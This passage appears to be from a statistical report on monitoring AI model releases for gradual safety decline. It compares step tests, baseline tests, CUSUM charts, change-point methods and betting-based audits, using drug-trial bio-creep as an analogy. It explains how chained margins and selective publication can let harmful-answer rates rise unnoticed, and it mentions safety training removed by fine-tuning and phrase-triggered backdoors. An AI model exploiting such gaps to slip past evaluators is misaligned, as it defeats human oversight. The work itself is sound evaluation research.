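| 2 | 7% | 16% | 38% | 3% | 11% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% | 61% | 2% | 26% |
| 4 | 9% | 14% | 80% | 2% | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 91% | 2% | 67% |
| 6 | 11% | 13% | 97% | 2% | 83% |
| 10 | 15% | 12% | over 99% | 2% | over 99% |

The step test never has more than a 17% chance of detecting the latest rise. Its power falls as the model gets worse, because the standard error of a rate grows as the rate rises from 5% towards 50%. The baseline test reaches 80% power at the fourth step.

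The chain of step tests is more likely to detect the decline than any single test in it. If the ten tests are treated as independent, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is about 77%. (The negative correlation raises this to roughly 82%.) But the chance is 40% even when nothing changes, so an alarm somewhere in the series is less than twice as likely for a model whose failure rate triples as for one whose rate stays the same. With the Bonferroni correction, the 77% falls to about 19%, so about four times in five the failure rate rises from 5% to 15% without an alarm.

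To be fair, a comparison between methods must set them to the same false alarm rate, as *Detecting Changes in Retinal Function* recommends for tests of slow vision loss. The researchers took 12 measurements from each of 30 eyes over a period too short for real deterioration, then shuffled them into 90,000 artificial series. Any decline a method reported in these series was a false alarm. A safety evaluator could shuffle repeated runs of an unchanged model in the same way.

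By that standard, the baseline test still performs much better. Ten baseline tests at the 5% level have a family-wise error rate of about 25%. This is lower than the rate for step tests because the baseline tests all share the first run, so their false alarms tend to occur together. With the Bonferroni correction, both methods have a family-wise error rate of at most 5%. The baseline test then reaches 80% power by the sixth step, when the step test's power is 2%.

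### Where the information goes

It would be natural to think that step tests do badly because each looks at only two scores. But together the ten steps contain the whole change, since the intermediate scores cancel:

(X₁ − X₀) + (X₂ − X₁) + … + (X₁₀ − X₉) = X₁₀ − X₀.

Chance errors in the intermediate scores also cancel, because an error that makes one step too large makes the next too small by the same amount. Only the errors in the first and last scores remain, so the total change has a standard error of 1.9 points, and a rise of 10 points is more than five standard errors. If the ten differences were independent, their sum would have a standard error of 6.0 points, and the same rise would be less than two standard errors. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of chat models across three generations, uses a no-drift reference that treats adjacent transitions as independent. That simplification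 barely affects the chance of at least one false alarm, but it would greatly overstate the uncertainty of a total change.

The evaluator loses evidence of a slow decline by reducing each difference to pass or fail. Suppose the measured scores happen to equal the true rates, 5%, 6%, 7% and so on up to 15%. The p-values of the ten step tests then lie between 0.24 and 0.33, so all ten releases pass. But comparing the last score with the first gives a p-value below one in ten million. At each step, the evaluator dismisses a rise of about half a standard error as noise, then uses the higher score as the baseline for the next test. CUSUM charts and trend tests avoid this by keeping the size of each difference.

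An alarm during a slow decline may not help much, because it points to only one update, which contributed a tenth of the decline. The evaluator may well re-run the test to check, and if the policy is to keep the better of the two scores, the chance of flagging the first step drops from 17% to about 7%. If the re-run clears the update, the developer dismisses the alarm as a fluke.

### Margins add up

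A chain of non-inferiority tests limits the decline at each step, but not the total. If the margin is d, k steps permit a total decline of k × d. With a margin of 2 points, a model that starts out failing on 5% of prompts could fail on 25% after ten releases without any release exceeding the margin.

A release that declines by the full margin has only a 5% chance of passing, so smaller declines are the realistic danger. Suppose each run uses 10,000 prompts, the margin is 2 points, and the true failure rate rises by half a point per release, from 5% to 10% over ten releases. There is about a 90% chance that all ten releases pass. A larger prompt set makes this more likely, because the evaluator can establish with more confidence that each small decline is within the margin. If the test instead compares every release with the original, the fourth release has a true rate of 7%, exactly at the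 margin, and passes only 5% of the time.

Margins set as a proportion of the previous release's score compound. A rule that allows each release 20% more harmful answers than the last permits a sixfold increase over ten releases, from 5% of answers to 31%. The preserve-half rule from drug trials is even worse, since it protects only an eighth of the original benefit after three steps.

Requiring each update to improve on some measure does not prevent slow decline. Feng and colleagues consider a rule under which an update must be better on at least one measure and within the margin on all the others. They construct a sequence in which each update worsens one of two measures by half the margin and improves the other by a quarter of it, alternating which one gets worse. Each update satisfies the rule, yet every two updates leave both measures worse by a quarter of the margin. For a chatbot scored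 on its rate of harmful answers and its rate of refusing harmless requests, with a margin of 2 points on each, ten such releases would worsen both rates by 2.5 points.

Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, which rules out this kind of creep. In a later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), Feng warns against repeatedly applying tests designed for a single update, because their errors accumulate and the gradual deterioration known as bio-creep can get through. Feng and colleagues also simulated bio-creep.

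### Lucky and unlucky runs

The step test's 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the scores the previous release might have received. Once that score is known, the rate for the next test can be very different. Suppose releases B and C both have a true rate of 5%, and B happens to score 3%, as about one run in fifty would. C will probably score near 5%, which looks like a decline. With 500 fresh prompts, the chance of a false alarm is about 45%. This is regression to the mean, in which an extreme result is usually followed by a more ordinary one even though the thing measured hasn't changed.

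An unlucky run has the opposite effect and can hide a real decline, because the next release is compared with a score worse than the true rate. If B's true rate is 5% but it scores 7%, and C's true rate is 8%, the step test will flag C only about 6% of the time. Before B's score is known, the test has a 61% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%.

Developers can make extreme scores more likely by choosing which releases to publish. Suppose a developer trains five candidates, all with a true rate of 5%, and releases the one that scores lowest on 500 prompts. Its expected score is about 3.9%. If the developer tests just one candidate for the next release, and its true rate is also 5%, the step test will raise a false alarm about 17% of the time. The developer might conclude that the new training method did harm, when in fact the previous score was too low. Publishing only releases that pass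 a test creates a weaker form of the same bias, because good luck helps some of them pass.

Daly and colleagues describe a version of this problem in software performance testing. MongoDB's speed tests sometimes showed a drop for one build and then returned to normal, and such drops could disappear when staff repeated the test. The company also ran "canary" tests, whose results should never change, to check the test system. If a canary result moved, staff treated every result from that run as suspect. For a safety score, rerunning the evaluation on the previous release removes the selection bias, because the rerun's score played no part in the decision to publish.

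### What step tests do well

Step tests are still good at detecting abrupt changes, which may be what a developer fears most from a new training method or a configuration mistake. With 500 prompts per run, a step test will usually detect a jump from 5% to 10% in one release. It will detect a jump from 5% to 15% over 99% of the time, even with the Bonferroni correction. If the same ten-point rise were spread over ten releases, the corrected tests would miss it four times in five.

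Small average changes can also hide abrupt changes in particular behaviours. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) compared four successive versions of a text classifier by changing the inputs in ways that should have had a predictable effect on the output. They found 16 regressions over three updates and judged 11 serious enough to block a release, even though common updates could leave overall performance intact. Comparing the last version with the first could have missed any fault that one update introduced and the next repaired.

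A step test also helps locate the cause of a decline. When Mozilla's system finds a slowdown between two tested revisions, it tests the revisions in between, repeating measurements to reduce noise, to trace the slowdown to a single change. An AI developer could do something similar with intermediate versions saved during training, though a new release often changes the data, the training method and the safety filters together. When a baseline test fails at the sixth release, any of six updates could be responsible.

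The step test also matches the decision a developer usually faces when a new version is ready, which is whether to release it or keep the current one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests that runs whenever the model, the prompt templates or the document collection changes. The developer compares the results with earlier baselines, looks for faults such as weakened refusals, and accepts the update or rolls it back. If the original release is no longer available, knowing that the new version is worse than the original doesn't settle whether to ship it. Neighbouring releases are also more likely to have been scored with the same grader and settings.

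Croatian guidelines in *Post-analytical laboratory work* recommend that medical laboratories use a similar test, a "delta check" that compares a patient's result with the previous one. A difference beyond a set limit may mean that the patient's condition has changed or that something is wrong with the sample. The check can catch a significant change even when both results are within the normal range, just as a step test can catch a jump that leaves the score below an absolute limit. The formula for the delta check's limit includes a factor of √2 because both results contain error.

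Some of the alternatives also take longer to detect a change. MongoDB replaced its thresholds with a method that searches the whole history for points where the average changed. This greatly reduced false alarms, but the method needed at least three results from after a change to detect it, so it could not judge the newest run. MongoDB tested its software at least daily, so alerts typically came five or six days late. A developer with a new release every three months would have three releases in use before the method could flag the first.

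## Tests that use the whole series

Several statistical methods use more of a series than its last two scores. Many were developed for factories and drug trials. Most of the examples below apply them to the series that starts at 5% and rises by one point per release, with 500 fresh prompts in every run.

### The baseline test

The simplest of these methods is the baseline test, which divides the rise in the score since the first release by the standard error of that difference. Keeping the prompts and the grader unchanged since the first run becomes harder as the series gets longer.

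*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets up such a test for people who can reach a model only through its provider's API. The user records the model's behaviour once and later tests the null hypothesis that the provider is still running the same model. Feng and colleagues consider a similar rule for medical software, under which an update passes if it is acceptable compared with the version first approved. They think this can be useful when the first version is already very accurate. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, describes a reinforcement learning workflow in which a version that developers accept can become the reference for the next evaluation.

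The baseline's chance error affects every later comparison, but the evaluator needs to reduce it only once. Running the first release on 5,000 prompts instead of 500 lowers the standard error of each comparison from about 1.4 points to 1.0. With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, this raises the chance of detecting the decline at the third release from 26% to nearly 60%.

A fixed baseline also ignores improvements. Suppose a model's failure rate falls from 5% to 1% and then climbs back to 4%. The latest release fails four times as often as the best one, but it passes the baseline test because 4% is better than 5%. The evaluator could make the best release the new baseline, but should re-test it first, since its low failure rate was probably partly luck.

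### The Cochran-Armitage test for a trend

The baseline test ignores every score between the first and the last. The Cochran-Armitage test uses them all to ask whether a proportion tends to rise along an ordered scale. Medical researchers use it to check whether a response becomes more common as the dose of a drug increases. For a model, the release number takes the place of the dose. If every run has n prompts, the statistic is

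Z = Σ (t − t̄) x(t) / √( p̄(1 − p̄) × Σ (t − t̄)² / n ),

where x(t) is the score of release t, t̄ is the average release number and p̄ is the failure rate over all runs together. Early releases get negative weights and late ones positive weights, so a steady rise makes Z large. As in a step test, a one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when Z exceeds 1.645.

With three releases, the trend test gives the middle one a weight of zero, so it is the same as the baseline test. For releases A, B and C, which scored 4%, 6% and 8%, both tests give a p-value of about 0.004. The trend test gains an advantage as more releases are added. The table shows the power of both tests on the rising series at the 0.5% significance level, which corrects for ten tests.

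| Release after the baseline | True rate | Baseline test | Trend test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 26% | 29% |
| 4 | 9% | 46% | 58% |
| 5 | 10% | 67% | 83% |
| 6 | 11% | 83% | 96% |

By the tenth release, the trend test estimates the total change as precisely as a baseline test with 2.2 times as many prompts per run.

This advantage depends on a steady decline. If the rate goes 5%, 10%, 15%, 10%, 5%, the test detects no trend. It is also slow to detect a sudden change. When the first ten of eleven releases are level and the newest jumps, the trend statistic is about two-thirds as large as the baseline test's.

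More seriously, the formula allows only for chance in the measurement. Successive releases are different models, so their true rates will differ even without a trend. If the true rates scatter around an unchanging 5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a trend test at the 5% significance level will wrongly indicate a rise nearly one time in five. The evaluator can correct for this by estimating the scatter from the scores themselves, as in an ordinary straight-line regression. With only five releases that estimate is poor, so Z has to exceed about 2.35 instead of 1.645.

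### Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart devised the first at Bell Labs. An engineer plots a measurement from each batch against a target and investigates when it crosses a limit. For a safety score, the first step is to express each release's distance from the target in standard errors. With a target of 5% and 500 prompts, this is

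z(t) = (x(t) − 5%) / 0.97 points.

A Shewhart chart uses only the latest value and usually signals when z(t) exceeds 3, which here means a score above 7.9%. It is good at catching large, sudden changes.

An EWMA chart (for exponentially weighted moving average) plots a running average in which older scores count for less:

E(t) = λ z(t) + (1 − λ) E(t − 1).

With λ = 0.2, the newest score gets a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. A larger λ makes the chart behave more like Shewhart's, and a smaller one spreads the weight over more past scores.

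The CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k).

The total starts at zero, and the chart signals when the total exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps small chance deviations from building up, and not letting the total fall below zero keeps a run of good results from hiding a later decline. JMP, a statistics program, sets k by default to half the shift the user wants to detect. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes the chart as mainly a tool for detecting gradual shifts. The chart can be used for attribute data, such as counts of items that pass or fail, as well as physical measurements, and ISO's international standard *Control charts* (2021) covers this use.

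For the rising series, with k = 0.5 and a limit of 4, the expected scores give these totals:

| Release after the baseline | Expected score | z(t) | z(t) − 0.5 | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 7% | 2.05 | 1.55 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 8% | 3.08 | 2.58 | 4.66 |

The CUSUM signals at the third release, though the actual time varies by chance. If the 5% target is exactly right, it signals by the third release about two times in three and by the fourth almost always. A chain of step tests could easily have passed all of these releases.

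The other two charts also signal at the third release on the expected scores, though the Shewhart chart barely does. Much of the gain therefore comes from measuring every release against the same target. The running total matters more when a shift is small and stays the same size.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, demonstrates this with 15 random values whose true mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No value crosses the Shewhart limits, but a CUSUM with a limit of 5 signals at the twelfth value, five values after the change. The CUSUM is less good at dating a change than at detecting it. The usual estimate is the last time the total was zero, which here was at the first value, six too early.

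### Average run length

Engineers compare charts by their average run length, which SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines as the expected number of samples before the chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives values for charts that watch for changes in both directions:

| Lasting shift, in standard errors | Shewhart | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, limit 5 |
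|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM and EWMA charts detect a lasting shift of one standard error about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects very large shifts slightly faster, so engineers often run it together with a CUSUM.

The limit and the allowance determine the balance between false alarms and delay. A CUSUM that watches only for a worsening, with an allowance (k) of 0.5 and a limit of 4, runs for about 335 releases on average before a false alarm. Raising the limit to 5 increases this to about 930, but detecting a shift of one standard error then takes 10.4 releases on average instead of 8.4. In the rising series, the signal would come at the fourth release instead of the third.

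Changing the allowance has a larger effect. With k = 0.25 and a limit of 4, false alarms come about every 77 releases. With k = 1 they are more than 10,000 releases apart, but a shift of one standard error takes about 27 releases to detect.

A "head start" makes a chart more sensitive early on by starting the total at half the limit. The textbook chapter reports that this cuts the average delay for a shift of one standard error from 10.4 to 6.35, while the average run length without a change falls by only 7.5%, from 465 to 430. A head start is less attractive for a short series, because the 7.5% loss implies that about one unchanged process in thirteen raises a false alarm before the effect of the head start wears off. A model line may never get past this early stage, as a factory soon does.

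### Ten releases are not a production line

With these run lengths, control charts can be a poor fit for a model line. At four releases a year, 335 releases would take more than 80 years. Even the 10 releases that a CUSUM needs to detect a shift of one standard error would take two and a half years. Many series are shorter than that. *The Moving Target* follows four lines of open models with three generations each, which gives two steps per line. Its models are also not controlled variants of one another, so a change in score can't be traced to a single cause.

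More prompts can partly make up for having few releases. With 500 prompts, a rise from 5% to 6% is about one standard error, but with 5,000 it is more than three, and a CUSUM will usually detect it within two or three releases.

The target for a CUSUM is harder to set, because a developer may have only one run of the first release. Run-length tables apply to a process whose normal mean and standard deviation are known from a long period of stable production. If the first run scores too low by chance, the CUSUM adds the same error to its total at every later release. Taking the target from a single run on 500 prompts raises the chance of a false alarm within ten releases from about 2% to more than 20%. If the first run has 5,000 prompts, the chance is about 5%.

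A noisy target also removes most of the CUSUM's advantage. With such a target, the CUSUM detects the example decline by the third release about 60% of the time, and by the fourth about 85%. Repeated baseline tests at the 5% level detect it about as often, with a similar rate of false alarms. For a short series with a poorly measured first release, there is little reason to prefer the more complicated CUSUM.

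Finally, a control chart tests whether a process has stayed the same, but a developer changes the model on purpose. With 10,000 prompts per run, the standard error is 0.22 points, so a chart can signal on a rise too small to matter. The evaluator can deal with this by setting the allowance in percentage points of harm. With an allowance of 1 point, the total grows only when a release scores more than 1 point above the target, regardless of the number of prompts.

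A deployed system that users query all day is much closer to a production line. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 commercial model endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months. The test compared the probabilities that each endpoint assigned to a single word in two neighbouring windows of 24 samples. It flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. Such a strict limit is practical with thousands of checks per endpoint. The method can detect that a provider has changed something, but not whether the model has become less safe. It could also miss a slow drift, because both windows move forward.

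### Change-point detection

Control charts are one form of change-point detection, which looks for the time when a series began to behave differently. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends change-point detection for monitoring deployed models, using scores for properties such as refusal behaviour or calibration. In the simplest version, the scores follow one distribution before an unknown time and another afterwards. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as a statistic passes a threshold, which the analyst chooses to limit false alarms while still detecting the change quickly. Xie points out that this version is complicated by real interactions, which depend on earlier ones, and by behaviour that may keep changing after the first change. The paper is a proposal and reports no measurements.

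An evaluator can also search a finished series for a change in the failure rate, as MongoDB does with its speed tests. For each possible split, the evaluator pools the runs on each side, compares the two failure rates, and keeps the split with the largest difference relative to its standard error. Suppose five releases have a failure rate of 5% and the next six have a rate of 8%. The step test at the jump gives an average difference of 1.9 standard errors. Pooling the runs on each side raises this to 4.5, well above the threshold of 2.6 under a Bonferroni correction for ten possible splits.

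This extra power comes from releases after the change, so the method is better for finding out what went wrong than for deciding on the newest release. It also assumes that the rate is constant on each side of the split. If the rate rose steadily instead, the method would correctly show that the later releases are worse, but it would attribute the whole increase to one release in the middle, even though the increase was spread across all of them.

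### Tests that stay valid at every look

Fixed-level tests raise too many false alarms when someone checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant one. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated monitoring an automated grader by having it re-score answers that people had already labelled, and ran a z-test at the 5% level on the most recent results after every new score. When the grader never changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

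A sequential, or "anytime-valid", test avoids this by treating evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. An evaluator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole series.

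If the baseline rate is known to be 5%, one could bet on a rate of 8%. Each harmful answer then multiplies the wealth by 0.08/0.05, or 1.6, and each safe answer multiplies it by 0.92/0.95, or 0.968. At a true rate of 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. In the rising series, the expected 30 harmful answers in the first release reduce the wealth to 0.37. The 35 in the second release raise it to 1.7, and the 40 in the third raise it to 98, so the alarm comes during the third release.

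If the evaluator resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, the logarithm of the wealth is a CUSUM. Resetting prevents earlier losses from delaying the detection of a new decline, but it also gives up the lifetime guarantee, because a CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Without resetting, the wealth shrinks while the model is stable. After five releases at 5%, the wealth would be about 0.00000003, and it would then take six releases at 8% to reach 20. Better strategies reduce these losses by adjusting the size of the bets to the results so far.

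Li tested a method that uses adjustable bets against the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM. He set the Page-Hinkley limit using 60 streams without a change. Both methods kept false alarms below 10%. When he replaced the grader with a slightly more lenient model, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, compared with 8% and 40% for Page-Hinkley. The betting test also needed no unchanged streams to set its limit, which is useful for a new model line that has none. Each stream had 1,200 items, though, so the comparison is of little use for a series of ten scores and more relevant to the thousands of individual answers behind them.

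In the same paper, Li simulated a mild decline in quality within one topic. A test that pooled all the topics never detected the decline, even when the main grader scored 30% of the items, but separate tests for each topic detected it. A safety evaluator would do better to run a separate process for each harm category and raise the alarm threshold to account for the number of processes.

### The behaviour-shift audit

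Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, apply betting to the comparison of a current model with a baseline. The auditor puts each prompt to both models and scores both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The wealth is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε),

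where b is the baseline's score and b′ is the current model's. The function φ is a small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts to find whatever distinguishes the two sets of scores. Because it never trains on the prompt it is about to bet on, the odds stay fair.

The tolerance ε is the largest difference between the two sets of scores that the auditor is willing to ignore, so at ε = 0 the auditor tests for any change at all. A positive ε reduces the bettor's wealth with each prompt. With ε = 0.0038, this reduction divides the wealth by about 45 over a thousand prompts, so the test raises an alarm only if the difference is large enough for the bettor's gains to outweigh it.

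The first experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The researchers removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on harmful answers, and saved ten versions along the way. They tested every version 48 times against the original, with up to 2,000 prompts per test and a 5% false alarm rate. Even for the versions closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred, for versions that had changed more.

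The researchers measured false alarms by comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts, and the rate stayed below 5%. In a further comparison, they also applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard two-sample test, after every batch of 25 prompts. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the betting test's highest rate was 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, these rates correspond to two false alarms and one, so the mathematical guarantee is much stronger evidence than the experiment.

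The tolerance experiments are closer to what happens between releases. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as writing code or classifying text, and all five versions became more toxic. One became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With ε set to 0.0038, the difference produced by changing only the sampling settings, the test detected all five versions in all 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. As the researchers raised ε towards each version's true distance from the original, detections became rarer, as they should.

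In a translation experiment, the researchers set the tolerance to the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya, a multilingual model that translated better, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. The test detects improvements as well as declines, so a developer who gets an alarm still has to check whether the new release is worse.

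This audit suits a short series because it treats individual answers as its data, so ten releases provide thousands of observations, and because it reruns the baseline on every prompt instead of carrying forward an old, noisy score. The auditor therefore needs continued access to the baseline model.

The tolerance is harder to use than a margin in percentage points. It measures a distance that depends on the neural network, and the researchers' estimates of that distance were still rising when they had used every prompt in their dataset. The test can also miss rare failures, such as a backdoor that only a special phrase activates. Its 5% guarantee covers only one comparison, so if an auditor starts a new test for each of ten releases, the chance of a false alarm grows, as it would with any other test.

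### Spreading an error budget over an open-ended series

Alpha spending, a method from drug trials, sets in advance how much of a 5% allowance for false alarms each look at the data may use. One schedule uses half the remaining allowance at each release, but its shares shrink very quickly. In a gentler schedule, the shares fall with the square of the test number, so the first test runs at 3.0%, the second at 0.8%, the third at 0.3% and the tenth at 0.03%.

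Even the gentler schedule eventually leaves almost no power if the number of prompts stays fixed. With 500 prompts per run, a step test detects a jump from 5% to 10% about 87% of the time if the jump comes at the first test, 33% at the tenth and 6% at the hundredth. Feng and colleagues note that statisticians call this "alpha-death". No schedule can avoid it, because if every test's share stayed above some fixed level, the shares would eventually add up to more than the budget.

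The problem is manageable for a model line with 15 releases, because the number of prompts needed grows much more slowly than the shares shrink. To keep 80% power, the fifteenth test needs about 2.7 times as many prompts as the first, and the hundredth needs only about four times as many. A developer who can run that many prompts can keep the lifetime guarantee.

Alpha investing lets the error budget grow again. The evaluator starts with a small budget, uses some of it on each test, and gets some back whenever a test rejects its null hypothesis. The method limits a version of the online false discovery rate, which is roughly the share of all rejections so far that are false. It doesn't keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Each rejection increases the total, so a few more can be false without exceeding the limit.

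Whether this makes sense for safety depends on the null hypothesis. If it is "no decline", the evaluator earns budget by finding declines, so if a model line stays safe for years, later declines gradually become harder to detect. In a non-inferiority test, rejecting the null hypothesis means passing the release, so the developer earns budget through good releases. This is a better incentive, but the developer can spend that budget on weaker checks of later releases. Feng and colleagues build approval policies on a stricter form of this idea.

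### Matching the method to the pattern

For five to fifteen releases, the baseline test works best, provided the evaluator measures the baseline well or re-runs it. The betting test against a re-run baseline is also suitable, and the trend test is a useful addition from about the fifth release. A CUSUM is worth using only with a well-measured target, and change-point detection is mostly useful for analyzing past releases. Methods with a fixed target can't detect that a model has lost an earlier improvement until it is worse than the target, so a developer still needs step tests or a re-run of the best release.

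| Method | Jump that lasts | Slow decline | One bad release | Improvement, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step test | Good, at once | Poor | Good, at once | Good only if the decline is abrupt |
| Baseline test | Good | Good | Good | Misses it until worse than the baseline |
| Trend test | Slow | Best, if the decline is steady | Poor | Poor |
| Shewhart chart | Good if large | Fair | Good if large | Misses it until worse than the target |
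| EWMA or CUSUM chart | Good, even if small | Good | Fair | Misses it until worse than the target |
| Change-point detection | Good, but late | Detects it, but dates it wrongly | Poor | Good, but late |
| Betting test against a re-run baseline | Good | Good | Good | May signal the improvement; misses the decline until worse than the baseline |

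## What simulations and drug trials show about a moving reference

A chain of non-inferiority tests can let safety decline a little at each step. Whether it does depends on what developers propose and what they compare it with. Medicine has the longest experience with such chains, because drug companies have tested new treatments against existing ones for decades. Statisticians have also simulated them for medical software that developers keep updating.

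### Bio-creep in drug trials

A company with a new drug for a serious infection can't ethically give half its patients a placebo if an effective treatment exists. Instead, it compares the new drug with the standard one, and if the new drug passes, it may become the standard in the next trial. In *Non-inferiority trials*, D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003) raised the concern that this could lead to bio-creep, a loss of efficacy over successive trials.

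Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, puts much of the blame on wide margins. If the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients, and a trial has 300 patients and a margin of 15 points, the new drug can pass even if its measured cure rate is 5.9 points lower. A drug whose true cure rate is 10 points lower, which leaves 50% more patients uncured, passes 18% of the time. Reducing the margin to 10 points raises the trial size to 672 patients, so companies have a reason to prefer the wider margin. Fleming warns that two or three generations of such trials could bring ineffective drugs to market.

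His main example is a series of antifungal drugs for patients who have a fever and too few white blood cells. The original drug reached the market in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence that it worked. A reformulated version then matched it, and both succeeded in 49% of patients. A third drug, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the reformulated version. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points worse to 0.1 points worse. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged this evidence inadequate in 2001. With a 15-point margin, voriconazole would have passed, and a fourth drug could then have been tested against it.

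The reformulated drug succeeded in 49% of patients in one trial and 30.1% in the next, and Fleming attributes the difference to different definitions of persistent fever. Anyone who compared the two trials without knowing this would have concluded that the drug had become much worse. Changing the grader between releases can likewise lower a safety score even when the model has not become less safe.

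### Whether it happens in practice

Fleming's example shows how bio-creep could happen, but not how often it does. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, approached this by taking the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials and simulating each trial 10,000 times. They wanted to know how likely it was that a treatment that passed was in truth worse than the standard. This depends on how many of the treatments entering trials are worse, so they tried three assumptions:

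| Share of tested treatments that are truly worse | Average share of passing treatments that are truly worse |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

The trials filtered out some inferior treatments, but under the middle assumption about half of the treatments that passed were still worse than the standard. The calculation counts any loss, however small, so it doesn't measure how much benefit patients would lose.

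An earlier study from the same group, Beryl and Vach's *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (2011), examined actual trial results and was more reassuring. It found results for 63 of 74 completed trials in a public register. On average, the new treatments did slightly better than the standard ones, or at least no worse, and the researchers concluded that a general decline was "not imminent, at least on average". If so, the middle assumption in the table is probably too pessimistic. However, the 11 trials without results may have gone less well, and an average is weak evidence about any particular field. Neither study followed a chain in which each successful treatment became the next standard.

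Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated such chains in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*. They varied the quality of the new drugs, the choice of comparator and the method of allowing for uncertainty about the comparator's effect. Bio-creep was rare except when they violated the constancy assumption, which is that the standard drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the trials that established its effect.

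Fleming illustrates this assumption with the antibiotic vancomycin. If resistant bacteria have become common, vancomycin may no longer work in many patients, and a useless new drug will look just as effective in a trial comparing the two. Similarly, if a new jailbreak gets past two successive releases of a language model equally often, comparing them will show no decline, although both are less safe in use than the earlier release was when developers first tested it.

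Patients who switch treatments during a trial also make the two drugs look alike. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) report in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* that if 10% of patients switch to the other arm, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. They also consider four trials in a row, in which the new treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. If 30% of the patients in each arm switch, the last treatment has a 7% chance of becoming the new standard. If nobody switched and each trial had its nominal 2.5% error rate, all four trials would wrongly pass the new treatment in about one of every 2.5 million sequences of four trials.

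This evidence suggests that non-inferiority testing can lead to bio-creep but does not always do so. Bio-creep requires either a supply of slightly worse products or conditions that hide how much worse they are.

### Tying the margin to the original evidence

Regulators try to prevent bio-creep by basing the margin on the evidence that the standard drug beats a placebo. The FDA's "95–95" method starts from the smallest benefit in the 95% confidence interval. Fleming applies it to a trial of bivalirudin, an anti-clotting drug for patients having a blocked heart artery opened. Earlier trials had found that the odds of death, a heart attack or an urgent repeat procedure were 1.82 times as high without the standard drug (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 2.32). The method takes the 1.40 and, to preserve half the benefit on a logarithmic scale, sets the margin at about 1.19. The new drug may therefore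 raise the odds by no more than 19%.

Bivalirudin's measured odds ratio of 1.09 looks acceptable, but the drug failed because the confidence interval extended to 1.32. Without the allowance for uncertainty about whether the old benefit still applied, the margin would have been 1.30, and the drug would have failed only narrowly. Fleming notes a weakness in the method, which is that the allowance depends on how precisely the trials measured the effects, whereas a change in conditions causes bias that more precise measurement doesn't reduce.

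Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about migraine prevention, where several similar drugs are now available, in *A victim of its own progress*. They recommend basing margins at least partly on the comparison drug's placebo-controlled trials, not only on its result in an earlier head-to-head trial. In cardiology, *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns of bio-creep when manufacturers test new heart stents and valves only against the previous generation. Some of those trials had margins that allowed the risk of a bad outcome to rise by more than half.

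Another solution is to put all the candidates into one trial. Researchers who want to shorten a course of treatment could test each shorter course against the last one that passed, but they could lose a little efficacy each time. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this by testing all the durations together. Schumi and Wittes report that the European Medicines Agency suggests including a placebo group wherever possible, to check whether the standard drug still works.

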